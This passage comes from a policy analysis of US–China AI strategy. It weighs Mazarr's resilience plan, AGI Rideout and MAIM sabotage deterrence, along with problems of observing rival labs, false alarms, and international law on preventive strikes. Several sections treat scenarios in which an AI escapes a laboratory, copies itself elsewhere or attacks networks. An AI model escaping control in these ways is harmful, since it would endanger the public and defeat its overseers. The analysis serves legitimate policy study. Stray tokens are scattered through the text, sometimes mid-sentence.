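Better intelligence is meant to make up for some of this. American agencies would follow AI progress in China and elsewhere, watch for misuse and loss of control, and learn to identify who was behind an attack. Mazarr expects this work to become more important than reporting on rival armed forces. But MAIM would require much the same spying to choose targets, so the spying may not reassure anyone.

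The United States would also keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind, since a government that feared falling that far behind might do something desperate. Both countries can follow this policy at the same time if they accept staying roughly even, but not if each insists on a large lead.

Resilience is the most important part. For AI projects, it means hiding, dispersing and duplicating facilities, and defending them against cyber and physical attack. For the rest of society, it means much better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery and practice at working while systems are down. Mazarr also includes work on aligning and controlling AI.

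This part conflicts somewhat with the demand for better intelligence. If both countries hide their facilities, each will know less about the other, and Mazarr's argument depends on that knowledge keeping them calm.

The plan still includes threats. Mazarr wants the United States to be able to retaliate in many ways, so that no state thinks it could get away with an attack aided by superintelligence. Unlike under MAIM, a state would face punishment for attacking rather than for building superintelligence.

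### Whether superintelligence will arrive gradually

All of this assumes that superintelligence will come in many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. Mazarr thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions are too complex and too subject to chance for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI helps a lot, people still have to validate the discoveries and manufacture the products, which could take years.

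He worries less about a sudden shift of power than about a growing series of separate harms, such as an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure or a model that causes damage on its own. Rival great powers would cause few of these harms, so bombing their data centers would be a poor remedy.

Leaders must also believe progress is gradual, and Mazarr thinks they mostly do. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts generally see a long contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that a single, profound threshold could change their minds.

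Progress in 2026 has been very uneven, as he predicted, but it hasn't been slow. In November, an Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the company's best public model scored only 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best score was 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Government plans based on that figure would have been badly out of date a year later.

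The automation of AI research is the hardest test of Mazarr's argument. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. So far this has happened in steps, as his argument would predict. But Hendrycks and colleagues worry about what happens once AI can do the research alone, and steady progress before that point is weak evidence about the pace afterward.

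Forecasters disagree about how near that point is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The researcher Ege Erdil is more skeptical, but in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026) he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is high enough that a national strategy should account for it.

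Mazarr can reply that even if research sped up explosively inside a laboratory, military power would grow more slowly, because new missiles and submarine detectors would still need factories, tests and trained crews. This reply works well for those weapons but less well for cyberattacks, because an AI could write the software and use it the same day.

He also says that his plan has "shock absorbers" in case of a sudden crisis. Suppose a spy reports that a rival's laboratory will begin a recursion in a few weeks. Under the pledge, the government would have to leave the laboratory alone and rely on its own defenses, which might be unfinished. If the government fears domination, it might reasonably accept that to avoid a war. If it fears that the AI will escape and kill everyone, good disaster recovery at home would do little to reassure it. Hidden and duplicated data centers would also make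 an escaped AI harder to shut down, even for the government that built them.

### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is meant to work however fast AI advances. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and to keep as many options as possible afterward. The strategy is not a plan for winning the race to AGI or for slowing it down. Its name recalls a term from nuclear planning, where riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond.

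Like Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller would make American AI more resilient so that an attack would disrupt it less. They emphasize military countermeasures more than he does, and want the United States to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces even as those forces change rapidly. The United States could carry out most of their recommendations by itself, whereas Mazarr's plan includes a bargain with China.

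That makes Rideout easier to start but less reassuring. A new defense against drone swarms might look to Chinese planners like preparation for an American attack, since it would also weaken China's response. Rideout doesn't assume gradual progress, but it would work much better with it. If a recursion produced new weapons every month, the countermeasures might always be late.

Frelinger and Mueller think the race is so dangerous because each state expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If a state could safely come second, it would have less reason to attack the leader. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives an economic reason to think it could. The first state to build advanced AI would start to benefit from it, but would also bear the losses from accidents and misuse. Jackson thinks some accidents are inevitable because people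 are adding unpredictable AI agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected.

Suppose the leader gains 10 points a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents, while a more careful rival starts two years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 2. The rival nets 8 points a year to the leader's 6, so it catches up eight years after the leader started. This is encouraging for a state that expects to come second, unless the leader uses its two-year head start to stop everyone else, as a government that fears a strategic monopoly expects it to.

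### Whether hardening prevents attacks or invites them

Mazarr would protect data centers, because a rival gains nothing from an attack that is bound to fail. But Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, would leave them exposed, because they think heavy protection looks like a bid for dominance and a rival might attack before it was finished.

Each arrangement could be stable if both powers followed it. The danger is greatest if they follow different ones, or while they move from one to the other. If the United States hardened its data centers on Mazarr's advice while China's leaders thought like Hendrycks, a purely defensive measure could provoke an attack.

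The simple model of preventive attack shows why timing matters. In the earlier example, the rival stood to lose 30 from the project, and an attack cost 10 with an even chance of working. Suppose the rival now puts the probability of that loss at 70%. Attacking today has an expected benefit of 10.5, for a net gain of 0.5.

If the project stays exposed, the rival does better to wait a year and find out whether the danger is real. There is a 70% chance that it is, in which case the rival attacks, for a gain of 15 and a loss of 10. Otherwise, the rival has no need to attack. Waiting is therefore worth 3.5 on average.

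Now suppose the builder starts hardening, so an attack next year would have only a one-in-four chance of working. That attack would be worth at most 7.5, less than it costs, so the rival would not carry it out. Waiting is therefore worth nothing, while attacking today is still worth 0.5. The rival attacks at once, even though the finished protection would have deterred it.

This supports Mazarr's advice if a state follows it early. Had the rival estimated the danger at 30% when the work began, an attack would have been worth only 4.5, and the builder could have finished without being attacked. Proponents of MAIM would object that the hardening itself alarms the rival. If hardening raised the rival's estimate from 30% to 70%, starting early wouldn't help.

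How alarming it is to protect AI infrastructure probably depends on what the builder protects and how. Backup power and better cybersecurity at ordinary commercial data centers also protect against criminals, and banks and hospitals need them anyway. Moving one enormous training cluster under a mountain is much harder to explain. A state could start with the ordinary measures and let inspectors see what its largest sites are doing, though it would then give up some of the concealment Mazarr recommends. If AI research is only a couple of years from full automation, even this modest program may be starting late.

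### The US–China channel

Mazarr's plan also needs the two governments to reassure each other, and in 2026 they began a dialogue on AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to launch it, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

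That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the proposal left out chip export controls. Trump and Xi agreed to set up the alert channel during Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, and planned another session for November. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

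Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For example, if an AI escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into American networks, a quick warning from Beijing could keep Washington from treating the intrusion as a Chinese attack. The dialogue would be less useful after real sabotage, because the saboteur would deny responsibility.

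The September agreement left most of the details open. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary published in China in early October, 玉渊谭天 wrote that the two sides still had to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how soon, and what happens if one side fails to report. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* still described the next session as scheduled for that month.

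Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to the Chinese state account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Neither account mentions a promise not to attack AI projects.

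This is modest evidence that reassurance is possible. The governments agreed on an alert channel about four months after agreeing to talk. The leaders also met as planned in Shenzhen, although the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to AI chips three days earlier. But nothing they have announced limits what either country may do to the other's laboratories. The talks have also been between economic officials, who don't command the agencies that would carry out sabotage.

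The same meeting showed how hard it may be for the two countries to accept parity. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and China could make the same argument for catching up.

MAIM's supporters can also welcome the channel, since Hendrycks and Khoja want the powers to discuss their red lines. A government could use it to warn of an accident or to warn that it will disable a laboratory unless the work stops.

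## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter or stop a project

A government's threat to sabotage a rival's AI project can make the rival stop only if the rival knows which work would bring an attack. The rival must also believe that the government would detect that work in time, could do serious damage, and would attack despite the risk of war. Finally, it must expect to lose more by continuing than by stopping. David Abecassis sets out a similar checklist in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* and argues that MAIM falls short on several points.

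A threat of sabotage can deter a project even if the attack would have failed, as long as the builder believes the threat. If the builder ignores the threat, an attack can still stop the project.

### The red line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the red line, but critics doubt that anyone could tell when one has begun. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that nuclear deterrence had an unmistakable trigger, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually.

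Events in 2026 support the critics. By November, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The figure comes from METR, an independent AI evaluator, which attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because the company would also have given its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. Anthropic had not fully automated its research. But if the speedup grows from two times to three and then five, while people do slightly less each month, a rival may have no particular day on which to announce that the company has crossed the line.

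Abecassis considers setting the line earlier, at the capabilities that would make a recursion possible, but sees little gain. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, so the limit would also apply to commercial products. Developers also can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it a good deal after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. Courts routinely apply vague words like "reasonable", and people still obey the law. Delaney argues similarly that no one knows precisely what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would be useless. They expect governments to refine the line through talks. If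 the talks fail, they expect a limited early attack to show the builder that it has gone too far.

A vague line can deter. A government about to hand a whole laboratory over to AI would know that it was taking a risk, however the line was worded. The vagueness matters more for a builder that is only partway to that point and sincerely thinks it has done nothing unusual. "Reasonable" has a workable meaning in law because courts have settled thousands of disputes about it. Rival powers have no such court, so they would have to settle disputes about the line by sabotage.

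### What an observer can see

Even a perfectly clear line won't deter a builder who expects to cross it unnoticed. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes four difficulties for a government trying to watch a rival:

- Computing power, chips and data centers are the easiest things to count, but they may be poor guides to progress.
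- Progress may come in bursts, faster than spies can report it.
- The work is spread over many laboratories, some with several sites.
- Spying good enough to track a project is also good enough to steal from it, so the builder will treat it as hostile.

Arnold's main example of the first difficulty is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 with much less infrastructure than American companies used for comparable models, partly by using better algorithms.

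Anthropic has since published stronger evidence. In December 2026 its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

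This affects how easily satellites could identify a training run. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume for MIRI's treaty, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 16 weeks. With their servers and cooling, those chips might draw 15 megawatts, less than 2% of what the hardware at the New Carlisle campus can draw. Many ordinary data centers are that big. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only a tenth as many chips over the same period. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic now wants regulation to start at 10²⁵ operations because a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some capable models.

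The day after Kaplan's post, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the news was really bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, was less worried. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's best methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three. A secret imitator would then still need around 10²⁶ operations to match a model that originally took 3 × 10²⁶.

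Counting chips remains useful for other reasons. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it examined to two innovations that help much more at large scale than at small. A small hidden project would therefore benefit less from better algorithms than the overall trend suggests. Besides training, researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a recursion would need them to run thousands of AI researchers. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

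Satellites and chip counts can show which countries and companies have enough hardware to attempt a recursion. If a country has very few chips, its rivals can probably stop worrying about it for now. But these methods can't show whether anyone with enough hardware is attempting one. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so an analyst who spots a huge new data center can't assume that it belongs to a frontier project.

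Even when the owner is a frontier laboratory, the same chips can serve customers one week and run experiments the next. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, imagine a company that uses 66% of its compute to improve its AI, then only 20% after it agrees to slow down. Its buildings would look the same from space before and after. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every task and let auditors check the logs. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stricter auditing could keep the error to around 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. This is encouraging for a treaty, but it doesn't help a government that has to watch from outside.

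A spy inside the laboratory would see more, and Hendrycks and Khoja think most laboratories would be easy to penetrate. It's less clear that the spy would understand what was going on. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

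Stolen internal figures could mislead a government badly. An obvious target would be a model's pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because later training had improved them. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did in 2022–2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities. An intelligence service that had only the loss figures would have seen no progress at Anthropic and might have thought a recursion was under way at OpenAI.

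Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. A rival would learn much more from these measures than from satellite images, but it would need a reason to trust them. Arnold warns that a builder that fears sabotage has a motive to understate its progress, perhaps through an AI-assisted disinformation campaign.

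Inspections could provide that reason, but they also create security risks. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were useful because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also act as spies. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, rather than the results of a calculation. The treaty that the two countries signed that year didn't cover underground tests. Daley expects the same problem with AI, where more access brings more assurance but also exposes more secrets.

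Abecassis argues that MAIM's route to inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to attack whenever a rival crosses a line if it needs inspections to know when that happens. It could threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival allowed inspections, which Abecassis regards as blackmail without a clear precedent.

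Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's talks and inspections would reduce it. This is a fair defense of the talks and inspections but a weaker defense of preparing to attack, because a government with an attack plan and a doctrine that justifies it will probably act on ambiguous evidence sooner than one without them.

### False alarms

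Suppose that intelligence agencies around the world suspect 1,000 AI projects over the years, and that 5% of them are dangerous. The agencies flag 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged projects, or about 32%, are dangerous. The agencies are usually right about a project, but harmless projects so outnumber dangerous ones that a small error rate produces most of the flags. A government that attacked every flagged project would hit 95 harmless ones and still miss five dangerous ones. A flagged project's 32% chance of being dangerous is also well below the roughly 67% that a government needed before attacking in the earlier numerical example of a preventive attack.

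A second source of evidence would help. If it were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first source's, about 50 projects would get both flags, and about 40 of those would be dangerous. That raises the figure to 81%. But the government would miss about ten dangerous projects instead of five if it required both flags, and the sources probably wouldn't be independent. A large purchase of chips for a national cloud service, which is Arnold's example of a false alarm, could mislead both satellite analysts and economists.

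The result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of suspected projects are dangerous, and nobody knows the real figure. If it were 30%, nearly four in five flags would be correct. Hendrycks and Khoja might well prefer that figure, since they say most frontier companies are planning for a recursion. The odds needed to justify acting should also depend on the action. A one-in-three chance of a dangerous recursion is a strong reason to demand an explanation but a poor reason to launch a missile strike.

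### Whether sabotage would do enough damage

Most critics accept that a great power could damage a rival's AI project but doubt that it could end one. Abecassis finds that each option would probably cause only a delay. Developers watch training runs closely, so they may notice tampering, and they can return to an earlier saved version. A cyberattack to destroy hardware would have to reach many kinds of equipment run by different organizations, and the owners could switch off the power once they noticed. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, seems to have affected only about 11% of those it could have reached.

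Abecassis has also watched tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down but carried on, and he had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in any game, though he admits that his sample is small. People who design and play such games also bring their own assumptions about how well sabotage works.

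Repeated sabotage can delay a project without stopping it. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work and a saboteur destroys two months of progress every six months. The builder gains four months of progress in every six, so the project takes about three years instead of two. To stop it, the saboteur would have to destroy work as fast as the builder did it, and keep finding new ways in after the builder had closed the old ones.

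Wildeford and Delaney add that the builder can adapt by rebuilding a ruined data center, moving training to another site, dividing a training run among many sites, or putting its equipment underground. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that all of this takes time and money that the builder needs for research. Delaney also suggests that a saboteur might not have to destroy anything. If it tampered with a model, or merely claimed to, the owner might be afraid to use that model in its armed forces. This tactic could work against a state that wants dominance, but real tampering could make a loss of control more likely.

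Because the owner of a finished model can copy it, a saboteur also has to act before training ends or find every copy.

Theft makes it harder still to keep any one state behind. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that stealing a model's weights is itself a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. That makes sense if the fear is that one state will dominate, but a state whose project has been sabotaged could also use theft to catch up. It might not even need the weights, because it could use distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns that let companies imitate frontier capabilities for a fraction of the usual time and cost. Anthropic estimates that its new defenses have cut the data these campaigns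 collect by 90 to 99 percent, so this route may be closing. A thief without enough chips would still struggle to run the stolen system at scale, as Delaney notes about China.

*Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that deterrence as a whole could not plausibly halt AI permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers could pass the old frontier without huge data centers. Deterrence might still hold back the most advanced systems for a while, and that time could be valuable for safety research. The paper argues that deterrence would be especially worth considering if there were substantial evidence that a catastrophe was close.

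*Against racing to AGI* mainly warns of a standoff in which milder methods have stopped working and missile strikes are the only threat left. One state might then wrongly conclude that its rival was training a record-breaking model at a particular site, perhaps because the rival had started to hide its work, and consider striking the site to keep the threat believable. This could happen even if only one frightened state had lost its cyber options. The paper takes no position on whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear war, which seems right given how little anyone knows about either.

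### Whether the saboteur would go through with it

A builder may believe that a rival could wreck its project but doubt that the rival would try. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China's leaders took that possibility seriously, they might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The builder could strengthen this fear by promising massive retaliation in advance. American leaders might also dismiss a Chinese warning as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Mazarr shares these doubts.

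Delaney thinks the escalation ladder partly solves this, because each step the saboteur takes makes the threat of the next one more believable. Hendrycks and Khoja add that military hackers need little encouragement to prepare attacks on a rival's data centers, because that is already their job.

The lower steps of the escalation ladder in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are believable threats, but they also seem least likely to stop a determined builder. A government can credibly threaten to spoil training runs, and the builder can plan for some spoiled runs. Destroying every large data center would set a project back much further, but the builder has good reason to doubt that a nuclear-armed rival would try. For MAIM to work, an attack must be mild enough for the builder to expect it and severe enough for the builder to fear it. Such an attack may exist today because laboratories are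 poorly protected. It may not exist for long if they improve their security while missile strikes stay as dangerous as they are now.

### Whether there would be time

Abecassis fears a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival had confirmed that it was happening. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years, which would leave plenty of time to respond. If it proved too fast, states could use inspections to enforce earlier limits instead.

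The estimate of months to years is more convincing than the conclusion they draw from it. Suppose a recursion takes six months. The rival's spies need two months to notice it, its analysts need another month to rule out a false alarm, and its leaders spend a month giving warnings and waiting for an answer. That leaves two months to sabotage the project, see whether the sabotage worked and try something harsher if it didn't, which might be enough for one or two steps of the ladder. A two-year recursion would give the rival time to climb the ladder slowly, as MAIM intends, but a six-week one would be over before the analysts had ruled out a false alarm.

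A short deadline also undermines other conditions, because a government with little time has to act on weaker evidence. It will therefore attack more harmless projects, and it may skip the warnings that were supposed to keep the conflict limited. Earlier limits would help, but the earliest and most visible are those on chips and data centers, which Kaplan's figures suggest are becoming less reliable. States would have to set these limits much lower than they once expected, and the limits would then apply to many more harmless projects.

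### Whether stopping is better than being stopped

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise an objection that would apply even if all the other conditions held. A state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked. In the words that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, halting "would entail essentially the same costs" as being attacked. The state therefore might as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

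Deterrence by denial always has this weakness when a state loses nothing by failing, but here a state that races may lose more than one that stops early. It may lose both the money it spends on a doomed project and its data centers, which MAIM would have let it keep using for ordinary AI.

How much the threat of sabotage matters depends on how much the builder values superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the builder and the project costs 10. If *p* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, racing is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10 on average, while stopping is worth zero. Sabotage would therefore have to succeed more than 90% of the time to make stopping the better choice, and the critics' doubts that it would do lasting damage make such a high success rate hard to believe.

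If a successful attack also punished the builder with wider damage worth 30, racing would no longer be worthwhile once *p* passed about 0.69. Abecassis therefore thinks MAIM would have to rely on attacks on targets other than AI projects, which would make it much more dangerous than the policy *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

The comparison also assumes that stopping leaves the builder no worse off. If the builder expects its rival to continue and win, it could lose everything by stopping, and even a poor chance of success would look attractive. Deterrence therefore works much better if the rival is visibly holding back too. Delaney thinks China might well agree to limit its own AI if it were worried enough to sabotage America's. Leaders may also be more cautious than the arithmetic implies. Abecassis points out that governments often avoid gambles with a high chance of failure, however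 large the prize, though he adds that fear of losing the race could make them more willing to gamble.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state would press on at all costs, but they argue that even if one did, MAIM would at least make it slower and more careful. This is plausible, and slower, safer development would be very valuable. But a policy that makes superintelligence arrive somewhat later and more safely would justify smaller risks than one that prevents a bid for it.

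### Why effectiveness matters for legitimacy

People who defend sabotage usually say that it is necessary to prevent a disaster, which can be true only if sabotage can succeed. If bombing a data center would only move the work to another site, the danger could not justify the deaths, however great it was, because the attack would not prevent the disaster.

An attack that only delays a project is harder to judge. A six-month delay might be necessary if a treaty was nearly ready to sign, or if researchers expected to fix a known fault in the AI before work resumed. It would be much harder to defend if the saboteur had no plan for those months, or if its own laboratories would use them to catch up. A government that claims an attack is necessary should therefore be able to say how long a delay it expects and how it will use the time. It should also explain why it thinks the target is one of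 the dangerous projects and not one of the more numerous harmless ones.

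## What international law allows

An attack that would stop a dangerous AI project may still be illegal. Lawyers largely agree on how international law treats missile strikes. They are less sure when a cyberattack becomes a use of force, and they disagree deeply about covert tampering and spying.

Sabotage needs a legal justification, but building a powerful AI is usually legal without one. Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025), finds that international law does little to regulate how states prepare for war in peacetime, including how they develop new weapons. A treaty like the one MIRI proposes would change this for its members.

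### Missile strikes

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Bombing a data center in another country is plainly a use of force. It is lawful only if that country consents, the Security Council authorizes it, or the attacker is acting in self-defense. The United States and China are very unlikely to consent to an attack on themselves, and both can veto an authorization, so the legal argument is mostly about self-defense.

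Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, ruled in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. O'Meara (2025) explains in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that a state that suffers such an attack may use force only if nothing milder would work, and only as much as it needs to end the attack. The state must also report to the Security Council immediately. D'Alessandra (2026) adds in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* that the burden of justification falls on the state using force, so the builder would not have to prove that its project was harmless.

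An illegal strike can also give the other side a right to use force. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) points out that there is no right of self-defense against lawful self-defense. If the United States illegally bombed Chinese data centers, in an operation grave enough to be an armed attack, China could lawfully use proportionate force to end the attack, and the United States would have no legal right to fight back. According to D'Alessandra, other states must not assist an act of aggression, which could create legal problems for an ally that had lent the United States an air base.

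### The *Caroline* and the meaning of "imminent"

Many lawyers also accept self-defense against an imminent attack, because a state that waits for the first missile to land may be unable to defend itself. They usually trace the standard to an 1837 raid in which forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that supplied rebels fighting British rule in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A historian quoted in *The Merits of the Case* thinks the raid hardly met this standard.

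The restrictive reading of imminence follows Webster's words closely and requires an attack that is about to happen. Some lawyers think Article 51 is stricter still and requires an attack to have begun. O'Meara finds widespread support among scholars for acting against an imminent attack, but says state practice is inconclusive. Almost all states and scholars reject preventive self-defense.

On the permissive reading, imminence depends on timing, how grave and likely the attack is, and whether peaceful alternatives remain. The test for timing is whether the state has reached its last window of opportunity to defend itself. O'Meara notes that the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, adopts this standard. The standard has limited support elsewhere, mostly in cases of terrorism. He warns that it invites abuse if the last window can come long before the attack.

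The US State Department came close to that position in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a defense of the war with Iran that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces. The department argues in a footnote that a state need not wait until an openly hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective chance to stop that government may come before it has the weapon at all. However, the department said it was not relying on imminence, because it considered the two countries already at war. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* replies that possessing weapons does not justify an attack without an imminent threat to use them, and that the United States took this view when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

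A permissive standard of imminence can be hard to distinguish from prevention. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* recounts a disagreement over the American view, which an Obama administration lawyer set out in 2016. Jack Goldsmith called it virtually equivalent to George W. Bush's preemption doctrine, while Daniel Bethlehem saw a big difference.

### Whether building an AI could be an armed attack

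In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen concluded that Chinese AI development was "extremely unlikely" to be an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defense as a response. They were writing about AI in general, so recursive self-improvement that might lead to superintelligence needs separate consideration.

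Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival's sole access to superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence". They may be right that those states would feel this way, but the claim of self-defense fails on the restrictive reading because only a capability is imminent, not an attack.

The permissive reading of self-defense might allow sabotage in an extreme case. Suppose a government has repeatedly promised to destroy its rival and has secretly ordered its armed forces to do so as soon as a laboratory finishes its AI. Recursive self-improvement begins next week, and afterward nobody will be able to stop the attack. A lawyer who accepts the State Department's argument about nuclear missiles could reasonably accept self-defense here too. Without the promises and the order, there is only a dangerous capability, which describes today's commercial laboratories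 much better.

A small chance of an attack does not justify using force, however great the harm would be. Existing nuclear arsenals could already destroy a rival state within hours, but their mere existence does not give every other state a right to bomb them.

The fear of losing control of an AI is harder to fit into Article 51 because nobody intends the harm. Intent arguably doesn't matter once an AI is attacking someone or about to do so, since a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals is equally devastating whether a general or an escaped AI launches it. But the laboratory's earlier work isn't an attack, because at that stage there is only a risk, and experts disagree enormously about how large it is.

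It's also unclear who would legally count as the attacker. If the AI escaped from a private company, its actions might not be attributable to the company's government. States already have this problem with hackers and terrorists who operate from another country. O'Meara says it remains unresolved whether such groups can commit an armed attack without a state's involvement. Some states claim a right to use force against them if the host government is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, but France has rejected this doctrine for cyberattacks. By analogy, a state under attack from an escaped AI might claim a right to destroy the data center running it if the host government refused to act.

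Self-defense would be easiest to justify once the threat was imminent, but by then the AI might have copied itself elsewhere, and an attack would be least likely to work. This is a serious defect in the law if loss of control is the main danger. The Security Council does not have this problem because it can authorize force before a threat is imminent.

### Cyberattacks that cause damage

A cyberattack can be a use of force, or even an armed attack, if its scale and effects are comparable to those of conventional weapons. According to O'Meara, there is no agreed way to make this comparison. A cyberattack that set a data center on fire would probably be a use of force, and one that took it offline for an hour probably wouldn't be. Destroying thousands of chips without hurting anyone is a harder case. Many lawyers think the Stuxnet attack on Iran was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note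 that no state has said so.

A cyberattack may also be a use of force but not grave enough to count as an armed attack. The saboteur has violated Article 2(4), but the victim still can't lawfully reply with missiles. This should in principle make the middle of MAIM's escalation ladder less dangerous, but the two governments may disagree about how grave the attack was.

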